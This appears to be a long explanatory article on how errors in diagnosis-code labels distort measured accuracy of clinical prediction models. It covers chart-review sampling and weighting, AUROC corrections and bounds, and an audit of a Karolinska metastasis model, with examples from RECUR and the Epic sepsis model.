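Tang and colleagues developed their method for rare outcomes, where it is feasible to review all the positives but not all the negatives. They first tested it on simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients, in which they knew every outcome. The outcome affected 5%, 10% or 20% of patients, and they reviewed all the positives and 150 to 400 negatives.

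Across 162 scenarios, the unweighted analysis overestimated sensitivity by an average of 12.9 percentage points. It underestimated specificity by 38.1 points and overall accuracy by 21.6 points. The weighted analysis overestimated sensitivity by about half a point and had almost no error on the other measures. The 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

They then tested RECUR, an algorithm that Ritzwoller and colleagues had published in 2018. To detect the return of breast cancer, it combines seven kinds of evidence from hospital and billing records, including metastasis codes other than those for lymph nodes, chemotherapy, expensive scans and hospice care. Four reviewers read the charts of all 3,336 eligible patients at Duke, who had surgery for stage I to III breast cancer diagnosed between 2015 and 2023. The team translated RECUR's code lists to Duke's data and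 kept its original threshold.

| | Patients | Recurrences | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, within 3 years | 2,503 | 108 | 63.0% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Duke, within 4 years | 2,051 | 136 | 64.7% | 95.8% | 52.4% | 97.5% |
| Duke, within 5 years | 1,649 | 156 | 67.9% | 94.4% | 55.8% | 96.6% |
| Original external validation | – | – | 74.7% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 97.9% |

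At Duke, about half of the patients RECUR flagged had no recurrence within the period, compared with 13% in the original validation. A research team that relied on the published PPV would have greatly underestimated its false positives.

The comparison is imperfect because the original validation counted recurrences over whatever follow-up each patient had, while the Duke team used fixed periods. RECUR also estimates when a recurrence happened, and the Duke team counted a flag only if the estimated date fell within the period. A recurrence at 2.8 years that RECUR dated to 3.2 years would count as missed in the three-year analysis, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from wrong dates.

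Another difference is that the Duke team excluded patients who had no recurrence but too little follow-up. This removes false positives and true negatives but no true positives. On its own, the exclusion raises the PPV, so it cannot explain the fall from 87% to about 50%.

The choice of follow-up period can greatly change an algorithm's measured specificity. *Identification of recurrences in women diagnosed with early invasive breast cancer* compared an algorithm for English health data with the records of a trial of 1,930 women. Specificity was 77.7% when the researchers counted all follow-up from the start of the trial. When they counted only events from five years onwards, it was 97.0% in one arm and 94.3% in the other. The algorithm may have mistaken some treatment of the original cancer for treatment of a recurrence.

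RECUR also detects a broader outcome than metastasis. Of the 216 Duke patients whose cancer recurred at any time, 88 had a recurrence only in the breast or nearby tissue.

Because the Duke team had read every chart, it could check how well a sample would have worked. For the three-year analysis, it repeatedly drew 125 of the negative patients at random and estimated the sensitivity from each sample. The middle 95% of the estimates ran from 45% to 87%, and the true value was 63%. For the five-year analysis, with samples of 175 negative patients, the range was 56% to 85% and the true value was 68%. The wide interval in the worked example is therefore typical of a real review with about 150 negative charts.

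Tang and colleagues also tried to use the reading time better. After a random pilot of 75 negatives, they could read more charts from groups of patients in which missed cases seemed more common. This reduced the typical error by about 4% in simulations where RECUR-like scores strongly indicated where the missed cases were, but it brought no consistent improvement in the Duke data. A simple random sample is a good default, and it is easier to explain and analyse.

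### Reversing the effect on the AUROC

If label errors are unrelated to the model's score, researchers can reverse the formula for their effect on the AUROC:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (reported AUROC − 0.5) / (label PPV + label NPV − 1).

In the worked example, the divisor is 0.533 + 0.987 − 1 = 0.52. A reported AUROC of 0.70 then becomes 0.5 + 0.20 / 0.52 = 0.88.

The uncertain number of missed cases hardly affects the corrected AUROC, which is 0.88 with 5 missed cases and 0.91 with 135. The label PPV affects it much more, but the researchers know the PPV for the whole cohort because they have read every positive chart. If they want to correct only the AUROC, and can trust that the label errors are unrelated to the score, reviewing 150 negative charts may be enough. Correcting calibration requires reviewing many more, because with 5 to 135 missed cases, the share of the cohort that had metastasis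 could be anywhere from 2.8% to 7.2%.

### Counting patients as partly a case

Zawistowski and colleagues developed a more flexible correction, which can also allow for errors that vary between patients. The researchers first use the estimated error rates to train a model that predicts the true risk *r* instead of the risk of having a code. For each test patient, they then combine *r* with the label to work out the chance that the patient really had the event. For a patient with a code, this chance is

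sensitivity × *r* / [sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)],

and for a patient without a code it is

(1 − sensitivity) × *r* / [(1 − sensitivity) × *r* + specificity × (1 − *r*)].

If the label has the Medicare sensitivity of 68.9% and specificity of 98.0%, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a 90% chance of metastasis with a code and a 7% chance without one. The method counts this patient as 0.90 of a case and 0.10 of a non-case if there is a code, and as 0.07 and 0.93 if there is none. It then calculates the AUROC from these fractions.

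In simulations with known error rates, the correction removed nearly all of the error in the AUROC, even in the two extreme simulations where error rates varied with the score. It worked in those two because the researchers supplied the correct error rate for each patient.

In a real study, researchers have to estimate those error rates. For their model of hospital stays among older veterans, Zawistowski and colleagues drew 5,000 random patients, looked up the missing stays in Medicare's records and estimated how the chance of a missing stay varied with patients' characteristics. They did this 20 times. The corrected AUROC averaged 0.658, much closer to the true 0.669 than the uncorrected 0.592 was, but individual results ranged from 0.626 to 0.692. Only 2 of the 20 confidence intervals contained the true value, although 18 should have, because the intervals did not allow for uncertainty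 in the estimated error rates.

This test used far more information than most chart reviews can provide, because each sample of 5,000 contained roughly 900 missed cases, compared with two in the worked example.

The correction also relies on the model it is meant to test, because it uses the predicted risk *r* along with the codes to estimate each patient's chance of being a case. If the codes contained no information, that chance would equal *r*, and the corrected AUROC would depend only on the model's own predictions. An overconfident model would then get a high score. The less accurate the codes are, the more the result depends on unchecked predicted risks.

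### When errors follow the score

A correction that uses one error rate for everyone can make matters worse. In the earlier example of patients whom the hospital sees often or rarely, a score based only on contact had an AUROC of 0.61 against the codes and a true AUROC of 0.50. Every code in that example was correct, and the label NPV was 800 / 870 = 92%. The simple correction gives

0.5 + 0.11 / 0.92 = 0.62.

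The correction moves the result further from the truth because it assumes that label errors lowered the score's measured accuracy, when they produced all of it.

The correction works when it uses a separate label sensitivity for each half of the cohort. Among patients seen often, 18% have a metastasis code and the codes capture 90% of metastases, so the true risk is 0.18 / 0.90 = 20%. Among patients seen rarely, the figures are 8% and 40%, so the true risk is also 0.08 / 0.40 = 20%. The corrected model gives everyone the same risk, so its AUROC is 0.50.

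Researchers therefore need enough charts from each group to see the difference. If they read 100 negative charts from each half, they can expect to find about 2 missed cases among the patients seen often and 13 among those seen rarely. They should choose the groups before the review, based on what is likely to affect coding, such as the number of visits or whether the patient also uses another hospital.

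*Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies* (2026) reports an association that disappeared on chart review. The study compared rates of immune-related side effects from immunotherapy in cancer patients with and without an autoimmune disease. When a computer program identified the conditions from the records, patients with an autoimmune disease appeared to have side effects at 1.53 times the rate of other patients (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09). With full chart review, the ratio was 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), showing no sign of a higher rate. A prediction model trained on the program's labels could have learned to use autoimmune disease as a warning sign. The researchers' method, which combines a limited number of reviewed charts with the program's labels for everyone, gave results close to those of full review.

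### Estimating the true outcome from reviewed charts

In 2026, Zou and colleagues published a method that applies a similar idea to testing prediction models. According to Tang and colleagues, the method uses the reviewed charts to estimate the chance that each patient truly had the outcome, given the recorded outcome and the patient's characteristics. It then uses these estimates to measure the model's accuracy.

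Such a calculation must account for the patient's characteristics. Suppose the researchers in the worked example ignored them and gave every patient with a code a 53% chance of metastasis and every other patient a 1.3% chance. A reported AUROC of 0.70 would become 0.63, while the simple correction gives 0.88. Patients with the same label would all have the same chance, so the calculation would not reflect the model's ability to rank the real cases among them higher. But two missed cases are far too few to show how the chance varies with age, tumour stage or number of visits, so the researchers would have to take that pattern from another source or assume it. Tang and colleagues report that Zou and colleagues also called for more efficient ways of choosing charts.

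Researchers can avoid these assumptions by testing the model only on the patients whose charts they have read, using the true outcomes and each patient's sampling weight. This works even when label errors depend on the model's score, because they use the labels only to select charts. Tang and colleagues note that software for this kind of weighting exists.

Its weakness is again the small number of missed cases. In the worked example, the two missed cases account for 38 of the 118 units of weight. Suppose the model ranks the 80 confirmed cases, on average, above 85% of the patients without metastasis. The AUROC is then 0.87 if the model ranks the two missed cases above 90% of those patients, but 0.74 if it ranks them above only 50%. A team that plans to test its model this way should read many more than 150 negative charts.

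### When nobody can read the charts

Researchers without access to charts can borrow error rates from other studies or ask experts to estimate them. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* lists both options and warns that patients in an outside validation study must be exchangeable with those in the cohort, meaning that the labels are equally accurate in both groups. The Duke result for RECUR shows that this assumption can be risky, and accuracy estimates for metastasis codes vary even more.

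Zawistowski and colleagues recommend recalculating the AUROC over a range of plausible error rates. Suppose 5% of a cohort has a metastasis code and the reported AUROC is 0.70. In published results, selected metastasis codes had a PPV of 88% and a sensitivity of 81% in veterans with prostate cancer, while metastasis codes in colorectal cancer patients at Geisinger had a PPV of 44% and a sensitivity of 42%. The simple correction gives an AUROC of 0.73 with the first pair and 0.99 with the second. The model could therefore be fairly weak or almost perfect, and even this range holds only if the errors are unrelated to the score.

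Worst-case bounds avoid that assumption. Suppose all 150 codes in a cohort of 3,000 are correct, the reported AUROC is 0.75, and the researchers are confident that the codes find at least 80% of cases. The codes then missed at most 38. The AUROC is highest if those 38 patients have the highest scores of all the patients without a code, and lowest if they have the lowest scores. Moving them from the negatives to the positives gives

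highest: (150 × 0.76 + 38 × 1) / 188 = 0.81,

lowest: (150 × 0.75 + 38 × 0) / 188 = 0.60.

The 0.75 for the coded patients changes slightly because 38 patients leave their comparison group. These bounds are useful because the model does better than chance even in the worst case. With a label sensitivity of 42%, as for colorectal cancer at Geisinger, the codes could have missed 207 cases, and the bounds would be 0.31 and 0.92. False codes would widen them further. With bounds that wide, the researchers cannot say anything useful about the model until somebody reads charts.

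### Errors in the chart and in the reading

Tang and colleagues assume that chart review always finds the true outcome. In practice readers make mistakes, and weighting multiplies the mistakes they make in negative charts. If a reader wrongly sees metastasis in 1% of the charts of patients who don't have it, 150 negative charts will produce about 1.5 false findings, which become 28 nonexistent missed cases after weighting. A second reader should therefore check every apparent missed case, as well as a random share of the other negative charts to find metastases the first reader overlooked.

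A language model that read all 2,850 negative charts with the same error rate would also report about 28 false cases, compared with the 38 real ones.

Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes cannot find a metastasis that the chart does not record. Some of the 70 patients who seemed to have a false code may have had their metastasis diagnosed at another hospital. If this was true of 20 of them, the label PPV would be 67% instead of 53%, and the estimated label sensitivity would rise from 68% to 72%. Patients treated elsewhere for a metastasis may also have neither a code nor a scan report at the researchers' hospital. Reviewers would wrongly confirm their negative labels, which would make the measured label sensitivity too high.

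Agreement between two reviewers does not reveal outcomes missing from the chart, because both read the same incomplete chart. If patients whom the hospital rarely sees have thinner charts as well as fewer codes, the review will find too few of the cases their codes missed, and the corrected model will still underestimate their risk.

Charts that researchers cannot obtain cause a similar error. Tang and colleagues simulated a chart review in which patients with the outcome were slightly more likely to be reviewed than other patients with similar risk scores (odds ratio 1.2). The estimates of sensitivity and NPV became too low, and their confidence intervals contained the true value less often. If the charts of patients who died are harder to get, the estimates could instead be too high, because those patients are more likely to have had metastasis.

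Researchers can reduce these errors by requesting records from other hospitals, or by linking the reviewed patients to insurance claims and death certificates. They should report how many charts they could not obtain and how many ended too early, and repeat the calculation with those patients counted first as cases and then as non-cases. Some statistical methods also allow for an imperfect reference standard, such as a Bayesian one by Lu and colleagues that Tang and colleagues mention, but they need outside information or assumptions about how often the chart is wrong.

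## Auditing a published model that predicts metastasis

The Karolinska study by Rugolon and colleagues, published in March 2026, takes its metastasis labels from diagnosis codes. A reader can check the labelling rule step by step and estimate how much each weakness might matter.

### The model and its label

The study uses hospital records from 2006 to 2014 for four groups of patients, those with breast, colon, lung and prostate cancer. It aims to predict metastasis one month before diagnosis from six months of data: demographics and other illnesses, laboratory results, medications and clinical notes. Each patient therefore needed at least seven months of history.

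A patient counts as positive if the record contains a code from C77 to C79, and the date of the first such code is used as the date of metastasis. Each patient has a seven-month window that ends at the first of these codes or, for patients without one, at the last recorded event. The researchers excluded anyone who died during the window and counted other patients who died without a code as negative.

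The main model uses what the researchers call intermediate fusion, in which a separate neural network processes each kind of data and further layers combine the results. The researchers developed the model on 80% of each group and tested it on the other 20%.

| Cancer | Patients | AUROC, all data | F1, all data | AUROC, notes only | AUROC, all data except notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 743 | 0.837 | 0.845 | 0.804 | 0.671 |
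| Colon | 387 | 0.820 | 0.786 | 0.704 | 0.609 |
| Lung | 870 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.583 |
| Prostate | 1,890 | 0.861 | 0.845 | 0.791 | 0.686 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the clinical notes. The comparison is a little unfair to the models in the last column, which combine the data in a simpler way, but the difference is large. Early symptoms would appear in the notes, but so would a metastasis that a doctor has written down and that does not yet have a code.

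The F1 score combines a model's PPV and sensitivity in one number. The study uses the macro version, which averages the F1 for patients with the outcome and the F1 for patients without it. This average can make a poor model look better than it is. One colon model that used only medications put practically every patient in the same group but still had a macro F1 of 0.446.

The paper's text and its results table disagree on the models' sensitivity and specificity, so neither is safe to quote. Their average is still useful because it does not depend on which figure is which. If a model gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC equals this average. Such a model ranks a pair correctly when it flags the positive patient and not the negative one, and the pair is a tie when both get the same answer:

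sensitivity × specificity + ½ × [sensitivity × (1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity) × specificity] = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

A graded risk score usually has a higher AUROC than the average of its sensitivity and specificity at a single cutoff. The researchers also ran nested cross-validation, which chooses the model's settings without using the test patients. In all 32 rows of those results, the AUROC is within 0.02 of the average of sensitivity and specificity. The researchers probably turned the risk scores into yes-or-no answers before calculating the AUROC. If so, the published figures may understate how well the scores rank patients, and they are not directly comparable with AUROCs from other studies.

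### Lymph-node codes among the positives

In the breast cancer group, 36.3% of the positive labels are based on lymph-node codes. If all of these codes referred to regional nodes, such as those in the armpit, at most 63.7% of the positive labels would represent distant metastasis.

The study did not separate patients by stage, so some of these women may have been at the start of their treatment. For them, a C77 code could record cancer that a pathologist found in lymph nodes removed with the tumour. Notes from a month earlier may already have described the tumour and the planned operation. Predicting the pathologist's finding could be useful, but it is a different task from predicting that a treated cancer will soon appear in the liver.

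The AUROC of 0.837 is an average over both kinds of positive patient. An AUROC of 0.95 for the patients with node codes would imply 0.77 for the rest, while 0.70 would imply 0.92. The researchers could calculate the AUROC for each group from their existing data, because they know which code made each patient positive.

### A one-month gap and late codes

The prediction comes one month before the first code, so any coding delay of more than a month puts the diagnosis before the prediction. The coding delay at Karolinska is unclear. If it was as long as at the American prostate cancer clinic studied by Phuong and colleagues, doctors would have known about the metastasis before the prediction date in more than half of the positive prostate patients. In about a quarter or more, they would have known before the six-month observation window began, so all the data in the window would come from after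 the diagnosis.

Suppose half of the positive prostate patients had late codes and the model had an AUROC of 0.95 for them. Given the reported 0.861, the AUROC for the other half would be 0.77. If only 10% had late codes, the AUROC for the rest would be 0.85, so the published result would be nearly right. Coding habits differ too much between hospitals to say which case is closer to the truth.

Swedish data give more reason to trust the presence of a metastasis code than its timing. In *Clinical landscape of cancer metastases*, Riihimäki, Thomsen and colleagues (2018) used national hospital and death records to find where cancers spread. They describe Swedish discharge records as useful and accurate but warn that the date of diagnosis may be missing.

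### Metastases hidden among the deaths

To check their data, Riihimäki and colleagues examined records for 8,131 patients in the Swedish cancer registry who were diagnosed with stage IV colorectal cancer between 2002 and 2012. Hospital or death records listed a specific site of metastasis for 83% of them and a lymph-node, ill-defined or unspecified site for just over 5%. About 12% had no metastasis recorded. The researchers estimated underreporting at about 7%, after allowing for patients who were still alive. The 12% figure is more relevant to a label based on codes, because a living patient without a metastasis code is also a missed case.

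The Karolinska label probably misses more than this. It uses codes from one hospital's records, so it can miss a metastasis that another hospital treated. The national check also covered patients who already had metastasis at diagnosis, when doctors document the stage most carefully.

Among patients who died without a code, the share who had metastasis depends on the type of cancer. The Norwegian study *Are 90% of deaths from cancer caused by metastases?* gives the share of cancer deaths in 2015 for which the registries listed metastases. The last two columns of the table combine those shares with the assumption that the codes capture either 88% of metastases, as in the Swedish check, or 69%, the label sensitivity in *Validity of Diagnostic Codes to Identify Metastatic Prostate Cancer*.

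| Cancer | Cancer deaths with registered metastases | Uncoded cancer deaths with metastasis, if codes find 88% | The same, if codes find 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 75.6% | 27% | 49% |
| Colon | 80.2% | 33% | 56% |
| Lung | 77.7% | 29% | 52% |
| Prostate | 50.2% | 11% | 24% |

In colon cancer, 80.2 of every 100 cancer deaths involve metastasis. If diagnosis codes capture 88% of these, 9.6 have no metastasis code. The other 19.8 deaths don't involve metastasis and should have no such code either. That makes 29.4 deaths without a code, and 33% of them (9.6) did involve metastasis.

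The true shares are probably higher, especially for prostate cancer. Staff at the Norwegian registry said that doctors underreport metastases found after the original diagnosis, and clinical experience suggests that nearly all men who die of prostate cancer have metastases. But the table covers only deaths from cancer, and many older men with prostate cancer die of something else.

These missed cases could make the model look worse than it is. A patient dying of an uncoded liver metastasis probably resembles the positive patients, and if the model gives that patient a high score, the score counts as a false alarm. Late codes have the opposite effect, and the published results do not show which error is larger.

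Excluding deaths during the seven-month window removes some of the missed cases. But the last month of the window comes after the prediction, so the exclusion uses information that a doctor using the model would not have.

### Different prediction dates for the two groups

The prediction date is one month before the metastasis code for patients who have one, and one month before the last event in the record for the others. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends using one definition of the starting date for every patient.

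The two rules select different periods of a patient's care. Before a first metastasis code, patients are often having scans, biopsies or a change of treatment. Before the last event in a record, some patients are making a final routine visit, some are about to move away, and others are still in regular care when the data end in 2014. A model can separate many of these patients by how much care they received in the half-year. Patients near death are an exception, because they also receive a lot of care in their last months.

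Similar problems occur in hospital models. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes studies that use data up to the event for patients who have it, but data from the whole stay for patients who don't. The model can then classify patients as negative using things that happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator.

An example from heart disease shows how large the effect can be. Yuan and colleagues re-examined a study that measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in patients who were having a heart attack. They simulated the results of measuring the same patients at random earlier times. When they assumed that the level rises gradually before a heart attack, the association was 17% to 64% as strong as the published one, depending on the shape of the rise.

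Yuan and colleagues point out that this bias does not affect characteristics that never change. In the Karolinska data, the models that used only demographics and other illnesses had AUROCs between 0.540 and 0.677. The rest of the accuracy comes from data that change over time, for which the choice of dates matters.

The researchers could test for this problem without reading charts by using the calendar date of each prediction, or the number of notes in the window, as the only risk score. Retraining the model with the same milestone for everyone would be a better test.

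### The researchers' test of the notes

Rugolon and colleagues knew that the notes might reveal the outcome, so they removed every sentence that mentioned metastasis or a tumour stage such as M1 and tested the model again.

| Cancer | Single split, full notes | Single split, sentences removed | Nested cross-validation, full notes | Nested cross-validation, sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
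| Breast | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.852 |
| Colon | 0.820 | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.735 |
| Lung | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.819 |
| Prostate | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.864 | 0.838 |

The large drop for colon cancer comes from a test set of about 77 patients, where a few changed predictions can shift the AUROC substantially. Under nested cross-validation, which uses all 387 patients, the drop was 0.017. The largest drop in the nested analysis was 0.026, for prostate cancer, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

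This is good evidence against the simplest form of leakage. If the model had relied mainly on the word "metastasis" to identify known metastases, its accuracy should have fallen sharply in all four groups. Rugolon and colleagues also conclude that the model can find predictive signs even in notes stripped of any indication that a clinician suspected metastasis. The test does not support this, because a doctor can express suspicion in many other ways.

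The program removed sentences that contained "metastas", or a T, N or M with a space before it and a digit after it. Swedish doctors can also write *dottertumör* (daughter tumour) or *spridning* (spread), and the program would leave both in place. It would also leave a stage written as "pT3N1M1", because none of the three letters has a space directly before it. The pattern has a lowercase m in "metastas", so the program may not have removed sentences that begin with *Metastaser*.

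Notes can also reveal a known or suspected metastasis without using any of these words. They may say that the doctor has ordered a liver scan, referred the patient to palliative care or booked radiotherapy for back pain. The test also left the medications and laboratory results unchanged. The researchers compared the importance of different kinds of data using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. Medications were the most important for prostate cancer. Some of them could be treatments for a metastasis that doctors had already found, although a model that used only medications had an AUROC of just 0.614.

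The same search pattern would be more informative if the researchers used it to count how many positive and negative patients had a sentence about metastasis before the prediction date, then read those sentences. "No sign of metastasis" is harmless, but "new liver metastases on CT" shows that the prediction came too late. The model's lung cancer predictions depended heavily on a few inputs, so the researchers could also ask an oncologist to review the inputs with the highest SHAP values.

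Ramadan and colleagues recommend that every prediction study state where each kind of input comes from and when it becomes available. For this model, that would mean stating whether a note counts as available from the day of the visit or the day the doctor saved it, and when the codes for other illnesses entered the record.

### The case for the Karolinska study

Rugolon and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept from one hospital and say it is essential to test the model on other hospitals' patients and in real time. They name misclassification, coding delays and retrospective documentation as possible problems with the label. The dataset was not built for cancer research. They considered codes more reliable than labels taken from text.

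That choice is defensible because a label taken from the notes would have its own errors, and the model would then use the same kind of text to predict it. The researchers suggest combining codes with dates from notes or scan reports in future. Results from the Mayo Clinic support this. Kroenke and colleagues found that codes and a text search together were more sensitive to possible metastasis than registry, treatment-plan or drug data.

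The researchers also had a good reason to require seven months of history, since they wanted to leave out patients already in the last stage of palliative care. They acknowledge that the requirement may have biased the selection of patients and mixed different stages of disease.

The paper is less cautious in its conclusion than in its list of limitations, and proposes that clinics could use such models to monitor patients and choose who gets extra examinations. The published results show that the model can distinguish patients who will receive a metastasis code in a month from patients whose record will end in a month, but they don't show how often it identifies a metastasis that nobody has found yet.

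### The review that would settle it

The four test sets together contain about 778 patients. At half an hour per chart, reviewers could read them all in 389 hours and would not need sampling weights. The colon test set is too small to give a precise estimate, so they should read all 387 colon charts and use the nested cross-validation results for that group. This raises the total to about 1,088 charts and 544 hours. Long cancer histories may take more time to read, and a second reader would add further hours.

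The reviewers could begin with the clinical notes in the dataset, but they would also need scan and pathology reports and, where possible, records from other hospitals. For each positive patient, they should record:

- whether the cancer had spread beyond the regional lymph nodes
- the date of the first scan or biopsy that showed it
- the date when a doctor first wrote down a suspicion of metastasis

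For each patient labeled negative, auditors should look for a metastasis at any time up to the end of the record and note whether the patient died.

Sweden's National Prostate Cancer Register could help check the outcome labels of the prostate patients. It covers 98% of new cases and records whether imaging showed bone metastases at diagnosis, according to *Prediction of metastatic prostate cancer by prostate-specific antigen*. In the national data of Riihimäki and colleagues, 89% of men with recorded metastases from prostate cancer had them in bone. Linking the register to the Karolinska records would therefore identify most of the men who had metastases at diagnosis, but not those whose cancer spread later.

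The researchers should then remove everyone whose metastasis was known before the prediction date and recalculate the AUROC for new distant metastases, using the original risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. They should do this for both the published model and one retrained with prediction dates set at the same milestone for all patients, because chart review alone cannot correct the negative patients' prediction dates. If the retrained model's AUROC stays near 0.8, that would be strong evidence that the notes and other data contain early warning signs of metastasis. If it falls to around 0.6, most of the published accuracy probably came from diagnoses that doctors had already made or from the choice of dates.

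## What a clinician can conclude from such a model

Suppose researchers label metastasis by the codes C77 to C79 and report an AUROC of 0.85. Their result supports only the claim that, in one hospital's past records, patients who later received a metastasis code mostly had higher scores than patients who did not. If the label is a recorded death, the claim covers only deaths that reached the hospital's data. A clinician needs further evidence to know whether their patient is likely to develop metastasis and whether acting on the score would help.

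| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond the code-based result |
|---|---|
| Patients with high scores are more likely to have or develop metastasis | Chart review or registry data showing that label errors do not explain the result |
| The model warns of metastases that nobody has found yet | Dates from scans or biopsies that fall after the prediction date |
| A score of 20% means a risk of 20% | Calibration against the true outcome |
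| The model works at another hospital | A test on that hospital's own patients, with labels checked there |
| Patients do better if doctors act on the score | A trial |

A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model that detects metastases already described in the notes meets the first but not the second.

The name of an outcome can also mislead. *Impact of cancer outcome data source on the diagnostic accuracy of ovarian*, a study of English women who had a CA125 blood test, counts borderline tumours as ovarian cancer because some of its data sources cannot always distinguish them from invasive cancer. A doctor who reads "ovarian cancer" in a model's description would probably not expect it to include borderline tumours.

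Low scores need particular care in groups of patients whose metastases and deaths often go unrecorded, because the predicted risks may be too low.

### Moving a model to other data

In *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025) tested how much a model's accuracy depends on the data used to develop it. They built 475 logistic regression models from seven databases to predict nine conditions over the following year, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis. For each condition they used three or four outcome definitions, such as any diagnosis code, a code from a hospital stay, or a narrower list of codes. They also used three populations: patients at a health care visit in 2017, patients getting a flu vaccine that year, and everyone observed in the database from 1 January. They then tested each model on the other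 combinations of database, population and definition for the same condition.

Changing only the outcome definition or the population hardly affected the AUROC, but it did change calibration and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for an event, 0 for none). The predicted risks of individual patients also varied widely. When the database changed, the AUROC became unstable too. These findings come from the 237 models whose training data included more than 1,000 patients with the outcome, so small numbers are unlikely to explain them.

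Changing the outcome definition can make a model's predicted risks wrong without harming its ranking of patients. Suppose 4% of patients get a heart attack code of any kind within a year and 2% get one during a hospital stay. If the same sorts of patients are at risk under both definitions, a model trained on the broader one will rank patients well under either, but its predicted risks will average about twice the rate of heart attacks under the narrower one.

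The stable AUROC is only partly reassuring. The definitions were careful variations on the same idea, and Reps and colleagues warn that the finding may not hold for a highly inaccurate definition. They also compared the labels with each other rather than with charts, so they could not detect an error shared by all the definitions. They suggest recalibrating a model for each new setting by adjusting its predicted risks to match the event rate there. If the new hospital's codes miss a third of metastases, recalibrating to those codes will build that error into the predicted risks.

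Moving a model to another country changes the coding system as well as the patients. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues trained a model on 39 routine blood tests from 3,905 Munich hospital patients with ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The model predicts which of 162 ICD-10 diagnoses a patient will receive within two years. The researchers matched the German codes to American ones and applied the model, without retraining it, to the Boston hospital database MIMIC-IV.

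| Diagnosis group | AUROC in Munich | AUROC in MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Metastatic disease | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Bacterial infections | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Fungal infections | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Accuracy fell most for infections. Lübberstedt and colleagues describe three coding differences that could contribute. Rules differ on whether coders must add a code for the germ that caused an infection, the two systems divide heart and kidney disease into different subcategories, and hospitals have different financial reasons to record additional illnesses. But the American patients may also have differed from the German ones in ways that affect the blood tests. The researchers conclude that diagnosis codes alone are not enough to separate the two explanations, and that every code-based model applied in another country has this problem.

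Chart review in Munich and Boston could show why the model did worse in Boston. If the model predicts infections confirmed by chart review equally well in both cities, the diagnosis codes caused the drop. If it still does worse in Boston, the patients or their care differ.

### Which illness the score picks up

The Munich results also show that a model can seem to predict metastasis by identifying which cancer a patient has. The AUROC for metastatic disease was 0.73 across all test patients, but 0.61 among those with myeloma and 0.64 among those with ovarian cancer. In the ovarian group, 27.5% had the code C78, compared with 1.2% in the myeloma group. A model that can identify the type of cancer from blood tests will therefore rank many pairs of patients correctly, even if it cannot detect spread. This doesn't help an oncologist who treats only ovarian cancer, who should expect an AUROC of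 0.64 rather than 0.73.

Even the meaning of the code C77 may differ between the two cancers. For C77 alone, the AUROC was 0.83 in myeloma and 0.60 in ovarian cancer. Lübberstedt and colleagues suggest that in myeloma the code records a form of the disease that grows in lymph nodes and comes with low blood counts, which are in the model's input data.

Reincke and Aghaeepour, in *Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records*, found a similar problem in an existing model that predicts pancreatic cancer from a patient's sequence of disease codes. When they tested it on 2.3 million new patients, its scores predicted pancreatic cancer but also correlated with ovarian cancer. They call this outcome conflation and attribute it to factors the two diseases share in the records. A doctor who responds to such a score by examining only the pancreas could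 miss a cancer elsewhere.

The AUROC barely changes when a model for pancreatic cancer also gives high scores to patients with another cancer. Suppose a test set contains one million people without pancreatic cancer, 2,000 of whom have ovarian cancer. Even if the model scored all 2,000 above every patient with pancreatic cancer, it would rank only 0.2% of the pairs wrongly because of them, so the AUROC would fall by at most 0.002.

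Reincke and Aghaeepour reduced the conflation by training a model to predict several cancers at once, which forces it to learn what distinguishes them. This made the model more specific to cancer type without reducing its performance. Researchers with a metastasis model can first try a simpler check, which is to look at the scores of patients without metastasis who developed heart failure, had a serious infection or died. If these scores are as high as those of patients whose cancer spread, the model has learned to recognise severe illness.

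### The Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2022

Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it throughout the stay, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

Epic developed the model from cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, objected that billing differs between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so an order for antibiotics could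 both raise the score and mark the onset of the sepsis that the model was supposed to predict.

Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites for its sepsis model. In 2021, the Michigan team published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, which defined sepsis by CDC and Medicare criteria and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About 12% of the alerts were for patients who developed sepsis.

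Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh told Michigan Medicine that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and that Epic's definition was "not the one that is clinically meaningful". He did not accuse the company of miscalculating. Both AUROCs can be correct for their own labels. At another hospital, researchers who defined sepsis by ICD-10 codes measured an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model.

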